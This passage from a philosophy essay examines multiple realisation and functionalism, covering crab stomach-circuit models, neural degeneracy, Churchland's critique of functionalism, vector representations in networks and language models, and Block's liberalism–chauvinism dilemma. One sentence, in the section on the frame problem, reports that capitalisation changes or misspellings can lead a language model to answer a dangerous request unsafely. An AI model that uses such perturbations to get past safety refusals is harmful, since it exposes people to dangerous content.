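Better evidence of variety comes from the much simpler nervous systems of crabs and lobsters, in which a small network of nerve cells drives rhythmic movements of the stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this network, varying the strengths of the connections and the properties of the cells. Versions with widely different settings produced almost indistinguishable rhythms. They suggested that real animals may differ from one another just as much.

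Later simulations support this. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, a set of model circuits all produced rhythms with the same order and similar timing, but seven of their 15 adjustable settings ranged over more than 94 per cent of the values allowed. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives a general reason. A circuit has far more settings than its rhythm has features, which means that many combinations of settings must produce the same rhythm, just as many pairs of numbers add up to ten.

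In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question how much a database of models can establish about living animals. Even if real crabs vary as the models do, a stomach rhythm is not a mental state, so the result can show only that nervous systems can vary in this way. Polger and Shapiro's conditions would probably exclude this case anyway, because every version has the same three cells and the same mechanism with different settings. That is more like a difference in the length of a handle than a difference in the number of levers.

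The circuits also may not share a function. Two circuits that behave alike in normal conditions may respond differently when an experimenter injects a current. Block's standard for realising a machine table covers even inputs the system never receives, so by that standard circuits that differ only when disturbed have different functional organisations, and are not different realisations of the same one. Anyone who wants to count them as functionally the same has to say which disturbances don't matter.

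### Variation among people

Aizawa and Gillett argue that many human mental states have different neural realisers in different people, and in the same person at different times. If true, this is the claim that most threatens Lewis's and Kim's views. Much of the evidence concerns V1, the first area of cortex to process visual signals. In macaques, the layout of cells that respond to lines at particular angles varies between animals, as does the size of the bands of cells that favour one eye. Images taken over months show that, even in adult animals, a small percentage of the tiny spines through which neurons receive signals appear or vanish.

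They admit that nobody can yet connect these variations to differences in what the neurons do, or to any particular mental capacity. This is a serious gap, because Shapiro's test requires such a connection. So far the evidence shows that brains differ in detail, which Bechtel and Mundale had already accepted.

Aizawa has a good objection to the test, though. The light-sensitive proteins in the eye's colour receptors differ slightly among people with normal colour vision, but Polger and Shapiro deny that this is multiple realisation, because it is only individual variation. In a discussion of their summary of the book, Aizawa pointed out that they stated their conditions as sufficient for multiple realisation but used them as necessary ones when ruling cases out. They replied that they take the conditions to be both, at least as a guide to the evidence. That answers the logical objection,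 but there is still a worry about the fourth condition, because if all variation among normal people counts as individual variation, it is hard to see how any difference among them could count as multiple realisation.

Figdor argues that neuroscientists have adopted a version of multiple realisation. Biologists use the word *degeneracy* for the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function, as when different DNA sequences code for the same protein. In 2002 Cathy Price and Karl Friston applied the idea to the brain. They compared brain scans of healthy people with scans of patients who had brain damage, while both did tasks involving meaning, such as naming pictures. The patients had damage in areas that were active in the healthy people, yet they performed at normal levels, with entirely different areas active. Price and Friston concluded that the tasks did not require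 any of the areas active in the healthy brains.

This is the best case for different realisers in one species, because it concerns a mental capacity and the areas differ in more than detail. But the patients may not have done the task in the same way, since people can get normal test scores using different strategies. A person can read a word by sounding it out or by recognising it and recalling its meaning, and someone who has lost one method may use the other. Figdor suggests the cautious rule that a case counts only if different structures carry out the same strategy. Duplicates of the same structure, such as a second kidney, don't count as different.

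Critics can also argue that an apparently shared mental state is really several. Sea slugs, mice and humans all have memory, though their nervous systems are very different. Polger and Shapiro reply that "memory" covers several kinds of mental state, and that the physical differences correspond to psychological ones. The reply is reasonable here, because psychologists have independent reasons for distinguishing kinds of memory. But it would be too easy as a general policy, since anyone who looks for a psychological difference to match every physical one will usually find something.

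In *On Multiple Realization* (2017), a post on the Blog of the APA, Polger and Shapiro expect some psychological kinds to be identical with neural kinds and others to have several realisers. According to a reviewer for the BJPS Review of Books, they also accept one natural case of multiple realisation outright, the eye, which can form an image with a single lens, like ours, or with many small units, like an insect's.

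### How many ways are there to make a mind?

Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, thinks that evolution makes a variety of realisers overwhelmingly probable. Natural selection favours structures for their effects, so it cannot distinguish between two structures with the same effects. Competitors also keep changing the conditions in which a structure has to work, and over enough time some lineage will evolve a different structure that does the same job. "All genes consist of DNA" seemed true until biologists discovered viruses whose genes consist of RNA. Prions, the proteins that cause mad cow disease, pass on their shape without DNA or RNA. Thought is far more complex than heredity, so Rosenberg expects its realisers to be even more varied.

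The conclusion depends on there being at least two workable solutions for evolution to find, a condition Rosenberg mentions in passing. Heredity had at least two, but for hearing in birds and mammals evolution may have found the same circuit twice. A complex function might have more workable solutions, or it might have fewer because it makes more demands.

Rosenberg was also answering a dilemma of Shapiro's, which resembles Kim's argument about jade. If realisers do a job in the same way, they are not really different, and the higher-level kind can be reduced. If they do it in different ways, they may have nothing in common beyond the job, so there are no empirical laws about the kind. Shapiro thought that kinds such as "eye" would still be useful, because comparing camera eyes with insect eyes helps biologists see which features matter for sight. Rosenberg objected that such kinds would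 then only sort the things that need explaining, without explaining anything. Shapiro gives a better answer in later work with Polger. They hold that a science is justified by finding what makes a difference to what, and that psychologists do this whenever they change a mental process and observe a change in behaviour, even if the mental process is identical with a neural one.

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that functional roles themselves limit what can play them. Putnam's claim that mental states are multiply realisable seemed plausible when the brain appeared to work by all-or-nothing electrical signals, which many devices could imitate. Neuroscientists have since found that other processes matter too. Neurons also communicate through nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through the surrounding tissue. Astrocytes, which are not neurons, help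 regulate the connections between neurons. ATP, which supplies cells with energy, also acts as a signal. Because the brain evolved as living tissue, the processes that keep it alive are inseparable from those that handle information.

In 1980 Pylyshyn imagined engineers replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that had the same inputs and outputs. If those inputs and outputs include all the chemicals involved, the speed of each response and the lasting changes that a signal makes in the cell, a chip that matched them might have to be very like a neuron. It is also not obvious that a computer could simulate the whole process, because simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation.

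Functionalists can reply that most of this detail is not part of any mental state's role. Lewis's definition of pain mentions injury, belief and wincing, but not nitric oxide. In a 2018 review of Polger and Shapiro's book, Mazviita Chirimuuta argued that living things keep their patterns of activity stable while their parts constantly change, much as a tornado keeps its spiral. Descriptions of these patterns could apply to many different arrangements of cells. Cao agrees that such descriptions would be useful but is less confident that they exist. Cao's doubts concern a creature's mental life as a whole. For narrow abilities tested under restricted conditions, Cao is open to multiple realisation and even optimistic about it, since computer models already reproduce some of these abilities fairly well.

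Cao doesn't count any of this against functionalism. Mental states could still be what they are because of the roles they play, even if only something very like a brain could have states that play those roles. But functionalists would lose Fodor's assurance that psychology is independent of brain science, which Cao thinks nobody was entitled to assume without evidence. Functionalists and identity theorists might then agree about which creatures have minds and disagree only about why.

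## Why did Churchland judge functionalism mistaken after forty years?

Paul Churchland agreed with Fodor that very different materials could support the same kind of thinking, but rejected most of what functionalists had inferred from this. Churchland (2005), in *Functionalism at Forty*, looked back on a theory that had excited philosophy students in the 1960s and blamed it for almost half a century of misdirected research. (Cambridge University Press reprinted the paper in 2007.) The paper attributes seven claims to classical functionalists:

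1. All thinking creatures compute the same abstract function, or some part of it. The function takes a sensory input and a prior state and gives a movement and a next state. The creatures need not share the mechanism that computes it.
2. The main job of cognitive psychology is to identify this function.
3. The main job of AI research is to build new physical systems that compute it.
4. Folk psychology already describes the function, crudely and in part.
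5. Psychology cannot reduce to the neuroscience of human brains, because there are endless ways to compute the function and endless materials in which to carry out each of them.
6. Studying the brain in detail is legitimate, but it is a poor way to discover the function. Researchers will learn more from the behaviour of whole creatures.
7. Psychology is therefore methodologically autonomous, meaning that psychologists can find their laws without help from the brain sciences.

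Churchland judged all seven claims "outright false". Only claims 1, 4 and 5 are about the mind itself. The others are advice on how to study or build a mind, which a functionalist could ignore. For example, someone can hold that pain is whatever plays the pain role and also think that neuroscience is the quickest way to find out what that role is.

### Why slow brains outran fast computers

Classical AI researchers wrote explicit programs for intelligent behaviour. According to Churchland, this work had "hit the wall" by the early 1980s. Computers could make a start on any task, but each further step towards realistic performance took exponentially more memory, speed and programming. Adding memory also made it harder to find the relevant item. Computers took minutes or hours to do things that a brain does in a fraction of a second.

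On paper, the computer should have won easily:

| | Brain | Desktop computer in 2005 | Computer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles per second | 10² | 10⁹ | 10⁷ |
| Signal speed (metres per second) | 10 | 10⁸ | 10⁷ |

Churchland multiplied the two leads to get an overall advantage of 10¹⁴ for the computer. But the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and they all work at the same time, which cancels the computer's advantage. Since the brain can repeat this ten to a hundred times a second, Churchland concluded that it was ahead by one or two orders of magnitude.

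The multiplication is correct, but the leads should not be multiplied. A clock rate already tells us how many steps a machine takes each second, and fast signals are part of what makes a high clock rate possible. (A courier who makes ten deliveries an hour doesn't make more because the van is fast. The van's speed is already included in the ten.) Churchland also counted the brain's rhythm twice, once in working out the deficit and again when adding the repetitions. If we assume one operation per clock cycle and one per synapse, the comparison is:

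- computer: 10⁹ operations per second
- brain: 10¹⁴ synapses × 10 to 100 repetitions = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second

So the brain is ahead by a factor of a million to ten million. The corrected calculation supports Churchland's conclusion better than the original did, but it is crude because nobody knows how many computer operations one synapse is equivalent to.

It is less clear why this should trouble a functionalist. Neither a machine table nor a Ramsey sentence specifies whether a system works one step at a time or in parallel. If speed matters to a mental state, functionalists can include it in the state's role. For example, a creature that takes an hour to pull its hand out of a fire is not in a state with pain's typical effects.

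The philosopher Daniel Dennett had another reply, according to *Daniel Dennett "corrects" Paul Churchland* (2014), a post on a personal blog. He argued that researchers demonstrated the powers of neural networks by simulating them on ordinary computers, so the demonstrations show what step-by-step machines can do. This is right about what is computable, but Churchland had already granted that, and his complaint in *Functionalism at Forty* is about how long the computing takes.

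Parallel processing also seemed to solve the *frame problem*, the problem of finding what is relevant in a large memory. A conventional computer's processor has to fetch items from a separate store. A brain stores what it has learned in the strengths of the same synapses that do the computing, so every computation draws on stored knowledge without a search. Churchland concluded that the frame problem "simply evaporates". Experience with large networks suggests that it has shrunk but not vanished. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, report that a change of capitalisation or a few misspellings can lead a language model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request. All of the model's knowledge is available, but irrelevant details can still affect which parts of it influence the response.

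### Patterns of activity instead of sentences

Churchland's case against claim 4 depends on how brains represent things. The unit of representation is a pattern of activity across a large group of neurons, which we can write as a *vector*, an ordered list of numbers. The brain computes by passing a pattern through the synapses that link one group of neurons to the next, which turns it into another pattern.

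Suppose three neurons have activity levels of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, and each connects to two neurons in the next group. Each connection has a strength, or *weight*, which is negative if the connection dampens activity.

| | From neuron 1 (0.9) | From neuron 2 (0.1) | From neuron 3 (0.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights to neuron A | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.45 − 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.45 |
| Weights to neuron B | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.36 + 0.08 + 0.30 = 0.02 |

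The pattern (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) has become (0.45, 0.02). The grid of weights is a *matrix*, and computing the sums is a matrix multiplication. In most networks, each neuron then adjusts its total by a further rule. Learning consists of small changes to the weights.

With enough neurons, the possible patterns of activity form a kind of map. Matthew Brown, a philosopher whose doctorate Churchland supervised, gives an example in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026). A network that learns to sort photographs of faces into male and female comes to place similar faces close together, with typical male and typical female faces in separate regions and ambiguous faces near the border. For Churchland, concepts are such regions, and a creature interprets what it sees when its senses drive its neural activity into one of them.

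None of this looks like a series of sentences, but folk psychology describes people in terms of sentences. It says they believe *that* it will rain or hope *that* the bus will come, and it explains their actions by the logical relations between these sentences. Fodor thought that thinking literally consists of manipulating sentences in an inner "language of thought".

Churchland thought the idea that people think in something like sentences should have seemed implausible anyway. No other animal can learn much grammar, so other animals presumably do not think this way. The fine structure of human brains differs only slightly from that of other mammals' brains, so it would be odd if human thought worked on an entirely different principle. Churchland therefore compared folk psychology with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well enough but badly misdescribed how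 they move.

### Folk psychology as a failed theory

This comparison goes back to Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). *Eliminative materialism* is the view that folk psychology is a radically false theory that neuroscience will replace rather than reduce. On this view there are no beliefs or desires, much as there is no phlogiston.

Churchland first had to show that folk psychology is a theory. People explain and predict one another's actions very successfully, and they must rely on rough laws to do so. One is that anyone who fears that something is the case wants it not to be the case. Another is that anyone who believes that p, and believes that if p then q, will believe that q unless they are confused or distracted. Just as physical laws use the arithmetical relations between the numbers that complete predicates like "has a mass of n kilograms",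 the laws of folk psychology use the logical relations between the propositions that complete predicates like "believes that p".

If folk psychology is a theory, it could be false, and Churchland thought its record was poor:

- It has little or nothing to say about sleep, mental illness, how memory finds what it needs, or how someone catches a ball on the run.
- It treats learning as the storing of new beliefs. But infants have to learn how to form and store beliefs expressed in sentences, so this cannot be the basic kind of learning.
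- It has hardly improved since Sophocles. Its territory has shrunk, since people once explained the wind and the sea by their moods.
- It has no place in the story that runs from physics through chemistry and evolution to neuroscience.

The list shows that folk psychology is incomplete, but not that it is wrong about belief and desire. A theory can fail to explain sleep and still be right about why someone took an umbrella. Churchland admitted that such failures don't prove folk psychology false, and concluded only that we should take its elimination seriously.

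Critics object that eliminative materialism refutes itself, because nobody can sincerely assert it without believing it. Churchland replied with a parallel from his wife, the philosopher Patricia Churchland. If someone in the seventeenth century had denied that living things contain a "vital spirit", an opponent could have replied that anyone without vital spirit is dead and so can't assert anything. That reply assumes the theory under dispute, and Churchland thought the objection about belief does too. The eliminativist still has to give some other account of what asserting is.

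The main charge against functionalists in the 1981 paper is that their defence would protect any theory, however bad. Alchemists explained the properties of metals by spirits such as "mercury", which supposedly made things shine and melt. An alchemist faced with the new chemistry of atoms could have replied that being "ensouled by mercury" is a functional state, which a substance is in if it reflects light, turns liquid when heated, combines with others of its kind and so on. The alchemist could have added that chemistry cannot replace this state because many materials can realise it. The reply would have sounded reasonable, but it would have preserved a terrible theory.

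The parody shows that calling beliefs functional states gives us no reason to think that beliefs exist. Whether folk psychology is as bad as alchemy depends on the rest of the evidence. Nor does the parody count against functionalism as such. Churchland wrote that eliminative materialism is "strictly consistent" with the view that a thinking system's essence lies in its abstract functional organisation, but he denied that folk psychology describes that organisation correctly.

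The threat is therefore greatest for analytic functionalists such as Lewis, whose definitions fail if the platitudes of everyday psychology are mostly false. Psychofunctionalists can revise their definitions, although Churchland noted that Fodor's scientific theory still treated thoughts as sentence-like.

### Sentences inside the vectors

In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain thought. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can understand "cats chase dogs". A system that builds thoughts out of symbols has this ability automatically, but nothing in a network guarantees it. If a network did acquire it, they said, it would merely be implementing a system of symbols, and psychologists could go on studying the symbols.

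Griffiths and colleagues conclude that neural networks now meet the standards that philosophers and psychologists once used to argue for symbols in the human mind. Large language models (networks trained to predict the next word or part of a word) handle new combinations of familiar elements fluently. In one test, about 67 per cent of the sentences that the early model GPT-2 produced had a grammatical structure found in none of its training sentences. So people's ability to do such things no longer shows that they think in symbols.

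That supports Churchland, though the networks may acquire the same ability in a different way from people. A person learns a language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, whereas language models learn from trillions, and networks trained on the human quantity do much worse.

If a neural network represented "cats chase dogs" simply by adding up a vector for each word, it would represent "dogs chase cats" in the same way, because the order of a sum makes no difference. One solution is to combine each word's vector with a vector for its position, such as subject or object, before adding them up. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula of this kind to the internal vectors of many networks, including seven large language models. When they replaced a network's own vectors with those from the formula, its behaviour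 hardly changed.

They could also edit the structure. When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the network's representation of a sentence like "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, edits that moved an adjective worked 98 per cent of the time, and the average across all kinds of edit was about 90 per cent. The formula also usually worked for combinations it had not been fitted to, which suggests that the networks store words and positions separately and combine them systematically.

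McCoy and colleagues interpret the results as evidence for a position between Churchland's and Fodor's, on which the networks approximate a system of symbols without exactly being one. This undermines the step from "brains use vectors" to "thoughts do not have the structure of sentences", since a system can use vectors and still have that structure. It doesn't refute Churchland's conclusion about brains, though. The networks learned from sentences that people had written, so they may have acquired the structure from their data, and mice don't learn that way. Sentence structure is also not the same thing as belief, since a network could store "the bus is late" in well-formed parts without believing it or wanting the bus to come.

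The charge of "mere implementation" is also weaker than Fodor and Pylyshyn needed. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, compare psychologists to someone working out the rules of chess by watching games. A chess set can be made of plastic or coconuts, so no physical feature makes a piece a pawn. But an observer who sees eight identical pieces in the front row can infer that they probably all move the same way. McGrath and Russin conclude that multiple realisability may give psychology its own kinds, but it does not justify ignoring brains or neural networks.

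This is good support for Churchland against claims 6 and 7. It also shows that a functionalist loses little by giving them up, since McGrath and Russin reject both while defending multiple realisability. Philosophers still disagree about how independent psychology is of neuroscience. *Cognitive Capacities as Functional Natural Kinds* defends a functional study of the mind that can draw on neuroscience without depending on it.

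### Many materials, one set of laws

In arguing against claim 5, Churchland accepted that psychology has many realisers but denied that this shows psychology does not reduce. That inference assumes that different materials obey different laws, but they often obey the same ones.

- **Sound** travels through air, water and steel. In all of them it is a compression wave, which needs only an elastic medium whose particles move back and forth and pass energy on. Its speed depends on the material, but the law that speed equals wavelength times frequency holds in every case, and the same mechanics explains it.
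- **Temperature** was Nagel's example of reduction. Newton's laws apply to every kind of molecule, so the gas law reduces in the same way for oxygen as for helium.
- **Magnetic fields** with two poles surround iron bars, various alloys and coils of wire carrying a current. Any material will do if charged particles in it move in aligned circles, and Maxwell's equations explain the field in each case.

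Churchland added several more, including flight. Bats, dragonflies and helicopters all stay up by pushing air downwards, and Newton's third law explains why that works.

These examples refute the general inference from many realisers to no reduction, so Fodor would have had to say how psychology differs. He could have borrowed Kim's point that gases at the same temperature share a physical property, mean kinetic energy, and replied that his objection applied only to kinds whose realisers share no such property. Dollar bills and cheques do not seem to share one. Whether psychology reduces therefore depends on whether thinking creatures have a comparable physical property in common.

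Churchland also turned the argument against the functionalists. If no general laws explain what all the realisers do, the apparent unity of the higher science may be an accident, and its laws may not be laws. This is close to Kim's argument about jade, though Churchland hoped that the unifying laws would be found. *Functional Kinds in the Special Sciences* (2020) defends an alternative, using examples from early vision. On this view, different species can share functional properties even though their mechanisms are really distinct, and the kinds that scientists define by these properties are genuine if they are central to the explanations in successful models of cognition. The unity of a kind then depends on its role in explanation and does not require a reduction.

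### Two theories that might reduce psychology

Churchland proposed two theories general enough to cover every thinking creature. One, *nonequilibrium thermodynamics*, describes systems that stay far from a settled state as energy flows through them. Its main quantity is *entropy*, a measure of how dispersed energy is and so how little work it can do. Sunlight brings concentrated, low-entropy energy to the Earth, which eventually radiates it into space as dispersed heat. Living things use some of the energy as it passes to build and repair themselves.

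Churchland suggested that learning follows the same pattern. Light and sound reach the senses in a low-entropy form that carries information about the surroundings. The body later gives off the energy as heat, but some of the information remains as changes in the brain. Any creature that uses its existing structure to gain more in this way is an "epistemic engine", whatever it is made of.

This account of thinking is too broad, and it explains too little. Churchland pointed out that, because of evolution, a frog's body also carries a great deal of information about its pond. Energy flows alone do not distinguish what the frog has learned from how it has grown, let alone a fear from a hope. Churchland said that the theory captured only part of what makes something a thinking creature, and that it was a mere philosophical guess until there was an account of how brains store information.

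The theory of vectors and matrices supplies that account, because the mathematics of patterns and weights is the same for a mammal's brain, an octopus's brain, a silicon chip or an optical device. Reaction times will vary, since current in a wire travels much faster than a signal in a nerve, but the overall pattern of behaviour should be similar. Churchland took this to be the kind of general theory that functionalists had said nobody would find.

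Churchland used thermodynamics to answer Fodor's example of money as well. He agreed that nobody expects to reduce economics to the chemistry of paper, but argued that an economy, like a huge organism, takes in energy and materials, builds structures and gives off heat. Economics might therefore reduce to a science that applies whatever the currency is made of. Churchland claimed only that Fodor could no longer assume that it wouldn't.

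That is a fair point about the burden of proof, but the suggestion doesn't apply to the laws that Fodor was discussing, such as Gresham's law. Two economies could use the same energy and produce the same heat while one had money and the other had rationing. To reduce economics to physics, a physicist would need to find a thermodynamic difference between them that explained their different laws, and Churchland did not propose one.

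### Shared hardware and different functions

Churchland also attacked the idea that all thinking creatures compute the same function. Most of a person's synapses form after birth, in response to that person's own experience, so no two people have the same synaptic weights or compute exactly the same function. People from one culture compute similar functions, but chimpanzees, crabs and spiders also think, and they compute nothing like the human function. Churchland concluded that functionalists had got things "exactly backward", because thinking creatures share the "abstract form of our hardware" rather than a function. They all process vectors in parallel and learn by adjusting weights. He thought this design was so efficient that evolution would probably arrive at it on any planet with life.

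They would have, if they had believed claim 1. That claim describes a machine table, so its wording is fair to Putnam's early theory. But Block and Fodor had made much the same complaint about machine tables in 1972, and they concluded only that functionalists needed a less demanding way to say when two creatures are in the same mental state.

Later functionalists need much less than claim 1. They need only that you and an octopus can share a state that injury typically causes and that typically leads to avoidance, even if the rest of your mental lives is entirely different. Claim 1 itself allows creatures to compute only *part* of the same function, and Churchland's survey of the animal kingdom does not show that people and crabs have no part in common.

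Claim 1 is also a poor match for functionalists who care about what happens between input and output. Churchland's footnote defines a function as a set of input–output pairs, and claim 5 says that there are endless ways to compute it, which suggests that the inner steps are irrelevant. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, calls this view input–output functionalism and attributes it to Lewis and Armstrong. The functionalists Pelczar calls "mainstream" hold that the internal wiring matters, so a robot could behave just like a person and lack a mind because its brain worked differently. Even Lewis fits the input–output label poorly, since a Ramsey sentence requires several inner states that cause one another. In 1981 Churchland had described functionalism more accurately, as defining mental states by their causal relations to one another, to the senses and to behaviour.

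Functionalists also set out to explain what makes a state a *pain* or a *belief*, whereas the shared architecture might explain only which creatures can think. A person and an octopus may both be vector processors while only one of them is in pain. To say which, Churchland would have to describe what a particular pattern of activity does in each animal, which would be a functional description.

### Reduction, or functionalism in finer detail?

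Churchland ended by conceding to the functionalists that thinking creatures compute complex functions and that many different materials can carry out the computations. He thought both assumptions were as true and as important as ever.

These are large concessions. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), on how to assess whether AI is conscious, criticises people's frequent confusion of functionalism with computational functionalism, the narrower view that the relevant roles are computational. By that definition, someone who explains thinking by computations on vectors and allows that chips as well as neurons can perform them looks much more like a computational functionalist than an opponent of functionalism.

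Churchland would answer that the theory of vectors is a reduction, because it explains what whole creatures do by laws at a lower level, just as mechanics explains sound. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because compression waves in air and steel share physical quantities, such as pressure and density, that physicists measure in the same units. Activity levels and weights are instead defined by the part they play in the computation. An activity level is a firing rate in a neuron and might be a voltage in a chip.

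The laws differ too. The rule for multiplying a matrix by a vector is mathematics, so no experiment could refute it. It predicts what a physical system will do only if the system's parts are related as the matrix describes, and that is a claim about functional organisation. A physicist still has to explain separately why neurons and transistor circuits behave this way, which is how Fodor said special sciences relate to physics.

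McGrath and Russin say that Bechtel and Mundale could win only a "pyrrhic" victory for the identity theory by stretching "brain area" to cover silicon as well as tissue. Churchland's reduction has the same problem, but he has the advantage that the functional description is now at a much finer level than belief and desire, and nothing guarantees that beliefs and desires will reappear there. This seriously challenges folk psychology, but functionalists who take their definitions from science can accept it.

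### What became of the forecasts for AI

Churchland correctly predicted in 2005 that artificial intelligence had "a dazzling future" and that it would come from large electronic networks of the same general type as the brain. Neural networks now power the strongest AI systems, including in mathematics, logic and programming, where symbols had seemed indispensable.

Churchland was less right to expect that neuroscience would supply the most important constraints on models of the mind. Neural networks did take their basic design from the brain, but Brown notes in the Blog of the APA post that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is less like a brain than the networks Churchland wrote about. McGrath and Russin cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that AI has progressed mainly by giving general methods more computing power and data, rather than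 by building in theories of how people think. That lesson counts against copying the brain as much as against copying folk psychology.

Churchland also wrote that strictly speaking people have no software, and he wanted engineers to build electronic versions of the brain's parallel structure. Today's neural networks are software instead. Engineers can copy a trained set of weights from one machine to another and get the same behaviour, which relies on the distinction between program and machine that functionalists used as their model of the mind. *Mind the matter*, a paper on soft robots, objects that AI research still rests on functionalism for this sort of reason.

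Churchland did not foresee how important language would be to AI. In 1981 he called the use of language "an extremely peripheral activity", and in 2005 he expected AI to explore kinds of thinking that no animal had tried. That has partly come true, since McGrath and Russin note that networks already surpass people at some tasks, such as strategic games. But the most versatile networks learned mainly from human writing, which gave them abilities well beyond conversation. Even if language came late to the brain, as Churchland said, it may still be a very rich record of what brains have worked out.

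Brown accepts that a model trained on text gets its knowledge of the world second-hand, and thinks Churchland's low opinion of language gives us a way to criticise such models. Brown is more generous about whether they reason. People who deny that language models reason often assume that reasoning means going through sentences in a logical order, the folk-psychological picture that Churchland rejected. If reasoning is just the transformation of vectors in a space that maps the subject, then language models reason. In this simple form, the argument would also apply to a network that only sorts faces, and few people would say that such a network reasons about them. Anyone who accepts Churchland's account still has to say which transformations count as reasoning, and the obvious way is by what they contribute to the rest of the system.

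## Do functional definitions count too many things as minds, or too few?

Functionalists decide what has a mind by what its states do. If they describe these roles too loosely, they credit mindless things with mental states, which Block calls *liberalism*, and if they describe them too strictly, they deny mental states to creatures that have them, which he calls *chauvinism*. Functionalists had accused behaviourists of liberalism, since a perfect pretender behaves like someone in pain, and identity theorists of chauvinism, since an octopus may feel pain without human nerves. In 1978 Block argued that functionalists could avoid either fault only by committing the other.

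### Describing what goes in and what comes out

Only the words for inputs and outputs tie a Ramsey sentence to particular kinds of thing. Suppose a functionalist replaces these words with numbered inputs and outputs, so that anything with the right pattern of causes counts as having a mind. Economies have inputs and outputs, such as flows of credits and debits, and internal states, such as growing at twice the rate of interest. Block imagines a rich sheik who takes control of Bolivia's economy and rearranges its finances until it is functionally equivalent to him. The quantities he uses can be as odd as the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments, provided they affect one another in the right way. On the numbered definition, Bolivia's economy would then believe whatever the sheik believes. Block thinks that if anything is certain in this subject, it is that the economy would have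 no beliefs.

The obvious remedy is to say more about the inputs and outputs, but Block finds a fault in each way of doing so.

| How the definition describes inputs and outputs | The fault |
|---|---|
| By number only | It admits an economy |
| Light on the eyes, movements of arms and legs | It excludes snake-like creatures, and any that act by emitting magnetic fields |
| Signals in sensory and motor neurons | It excludes machines and anything else without neurons |
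| Actions, such as punching someone who has been rude | It presupposes a mind, so it is circular |
| A long list with an entry for each species | It doesn't explain what makes all the entries cases of pain, and functionalists had rejected the same kind of list when identity theorists offered it |

Some other physical description might still cover every mind and nothing else, but Block gives a reason for doubt. In his example, a fire has injured you so badly that you communicate best through your brain's electrical activity. An exciting thought produces a pattern that your friends read as a dot in Morse code, and a dull thought produces a dash. Your friends reply with bursts of electricity that give you long or short after-images. Your brain is now part of your input and output equipment. Functionalists hold that no single physical description covers every realiser of a thought. If those realisers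 can serve as outputs, no single physical description covers every output either. Block offered this argument to shift the burden of proof, not as a refutation.

Lewis has answers to some of these cases. He described a movement by what it would have achieved, and "getting away from whatever is doing the damage" applies to a slither as well as a run, but not to anything an economy does. He could also say that the burned person is in pain because the same brain state has pain's usual causes and effects in other people. Neither answer covers a species that has only ever acted by sending signals. A dot achieves something only because a listener takes it for a dot, so a definition that mentions listeners who interpret signals refers to minds again.

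How a functional theory describes inputs and outputs affects which creatures share a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts *long-arm* theories, which describe them in terms of objects such as lemons and fire engines, with *short-arm* theories, which describe them as events in the sensory and motor systems. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. On a long-arm theory, you and your double there have different beliefs, because only you have encountered water. Many philosophers think this is right, but you and your double both go to the kitchen for a drink, apparently for the same reason. A short-arm theory can account for that shared reason, but if it mentions neurons, it excludes creatures with other nervous systems.

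### Martians who read our novels

Analytic functionalists are more at risk of liberalism, because a theory that everyone knows is bound to be rough. They can reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that common sense contains more than first comes to mind. Patient questioning can bring out similarities and differences among mental states that people knew but had never put into words. Common sense also absorbs findings from science over time. These resources make the definitions finer, but they mostly concern states that people are aware of. A system that matched those states and did everything else in an utterly different way would still qualify. (Block's most famous example is a simulation of one person by the population of China, though its main lesson concerns feeling.)

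Psychofunctionalists can exclude such systems by including unconscious processes in their definitions, but this opens them to the charge of chauvinism. Block supposes that we meet Martians whose minds roughly match ours as common sense describes them. We trade with them, watch their films and read their philosophy journals, and find them no stranger than foreigners on Earth. Psychologists then discover that one species relies on a large memory where the other recalculates, one is born with abilities that the other learns, and one reasons from many axioms with few rules while the other does the reverse. If mental states are the states that human psychology describes, the Martians have never believed or enjoyed anything. Block calls that conclusion "crude human chauvinism".

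Psychofunctionalists could instead take their definitions from a universal psychology that covers every creature with a mind, but they would first have to decide which creatures have minds. If they decide by common-sense functional definitions, they might as well adopt analytic functionalism. Block allows that they could start, as geneticists and linguists did, with an intuitive list of cases and look for laws that cover most of them. Such a science might end up with a family of belief-like states and leave the status of many creatures undecided. Block concedes that the dilemma disappears for psychofunctionalists if such a science is possible, but in 1978 he saw no way of telling whether it is. The laws that would settle this question are the ones Kim doubted and Block later looked for, such as Shepard's curve for generalising from one experience to the next.

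### A rock that runs a program

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary object already realises every machine table without inputs and outputs. No one would have to organise the object first, whereas the sheik in Block's example had to work hard to give Bolivia's economy the right organisation. Putnam's target was computational functionalism, including his own machine-table theory of the 1960s.

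The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* illustrates the argument with a warming rock. Suppose a machine only alternates between two states, A and B, and the morning sun warms the rock by one degree a minute.

| Time | Temperature of the rock | State of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 10°C | A |
| 9:01 | 11°C | B |
| 9:02 | 12°C | A |
| 9:03 | 13°C | B |

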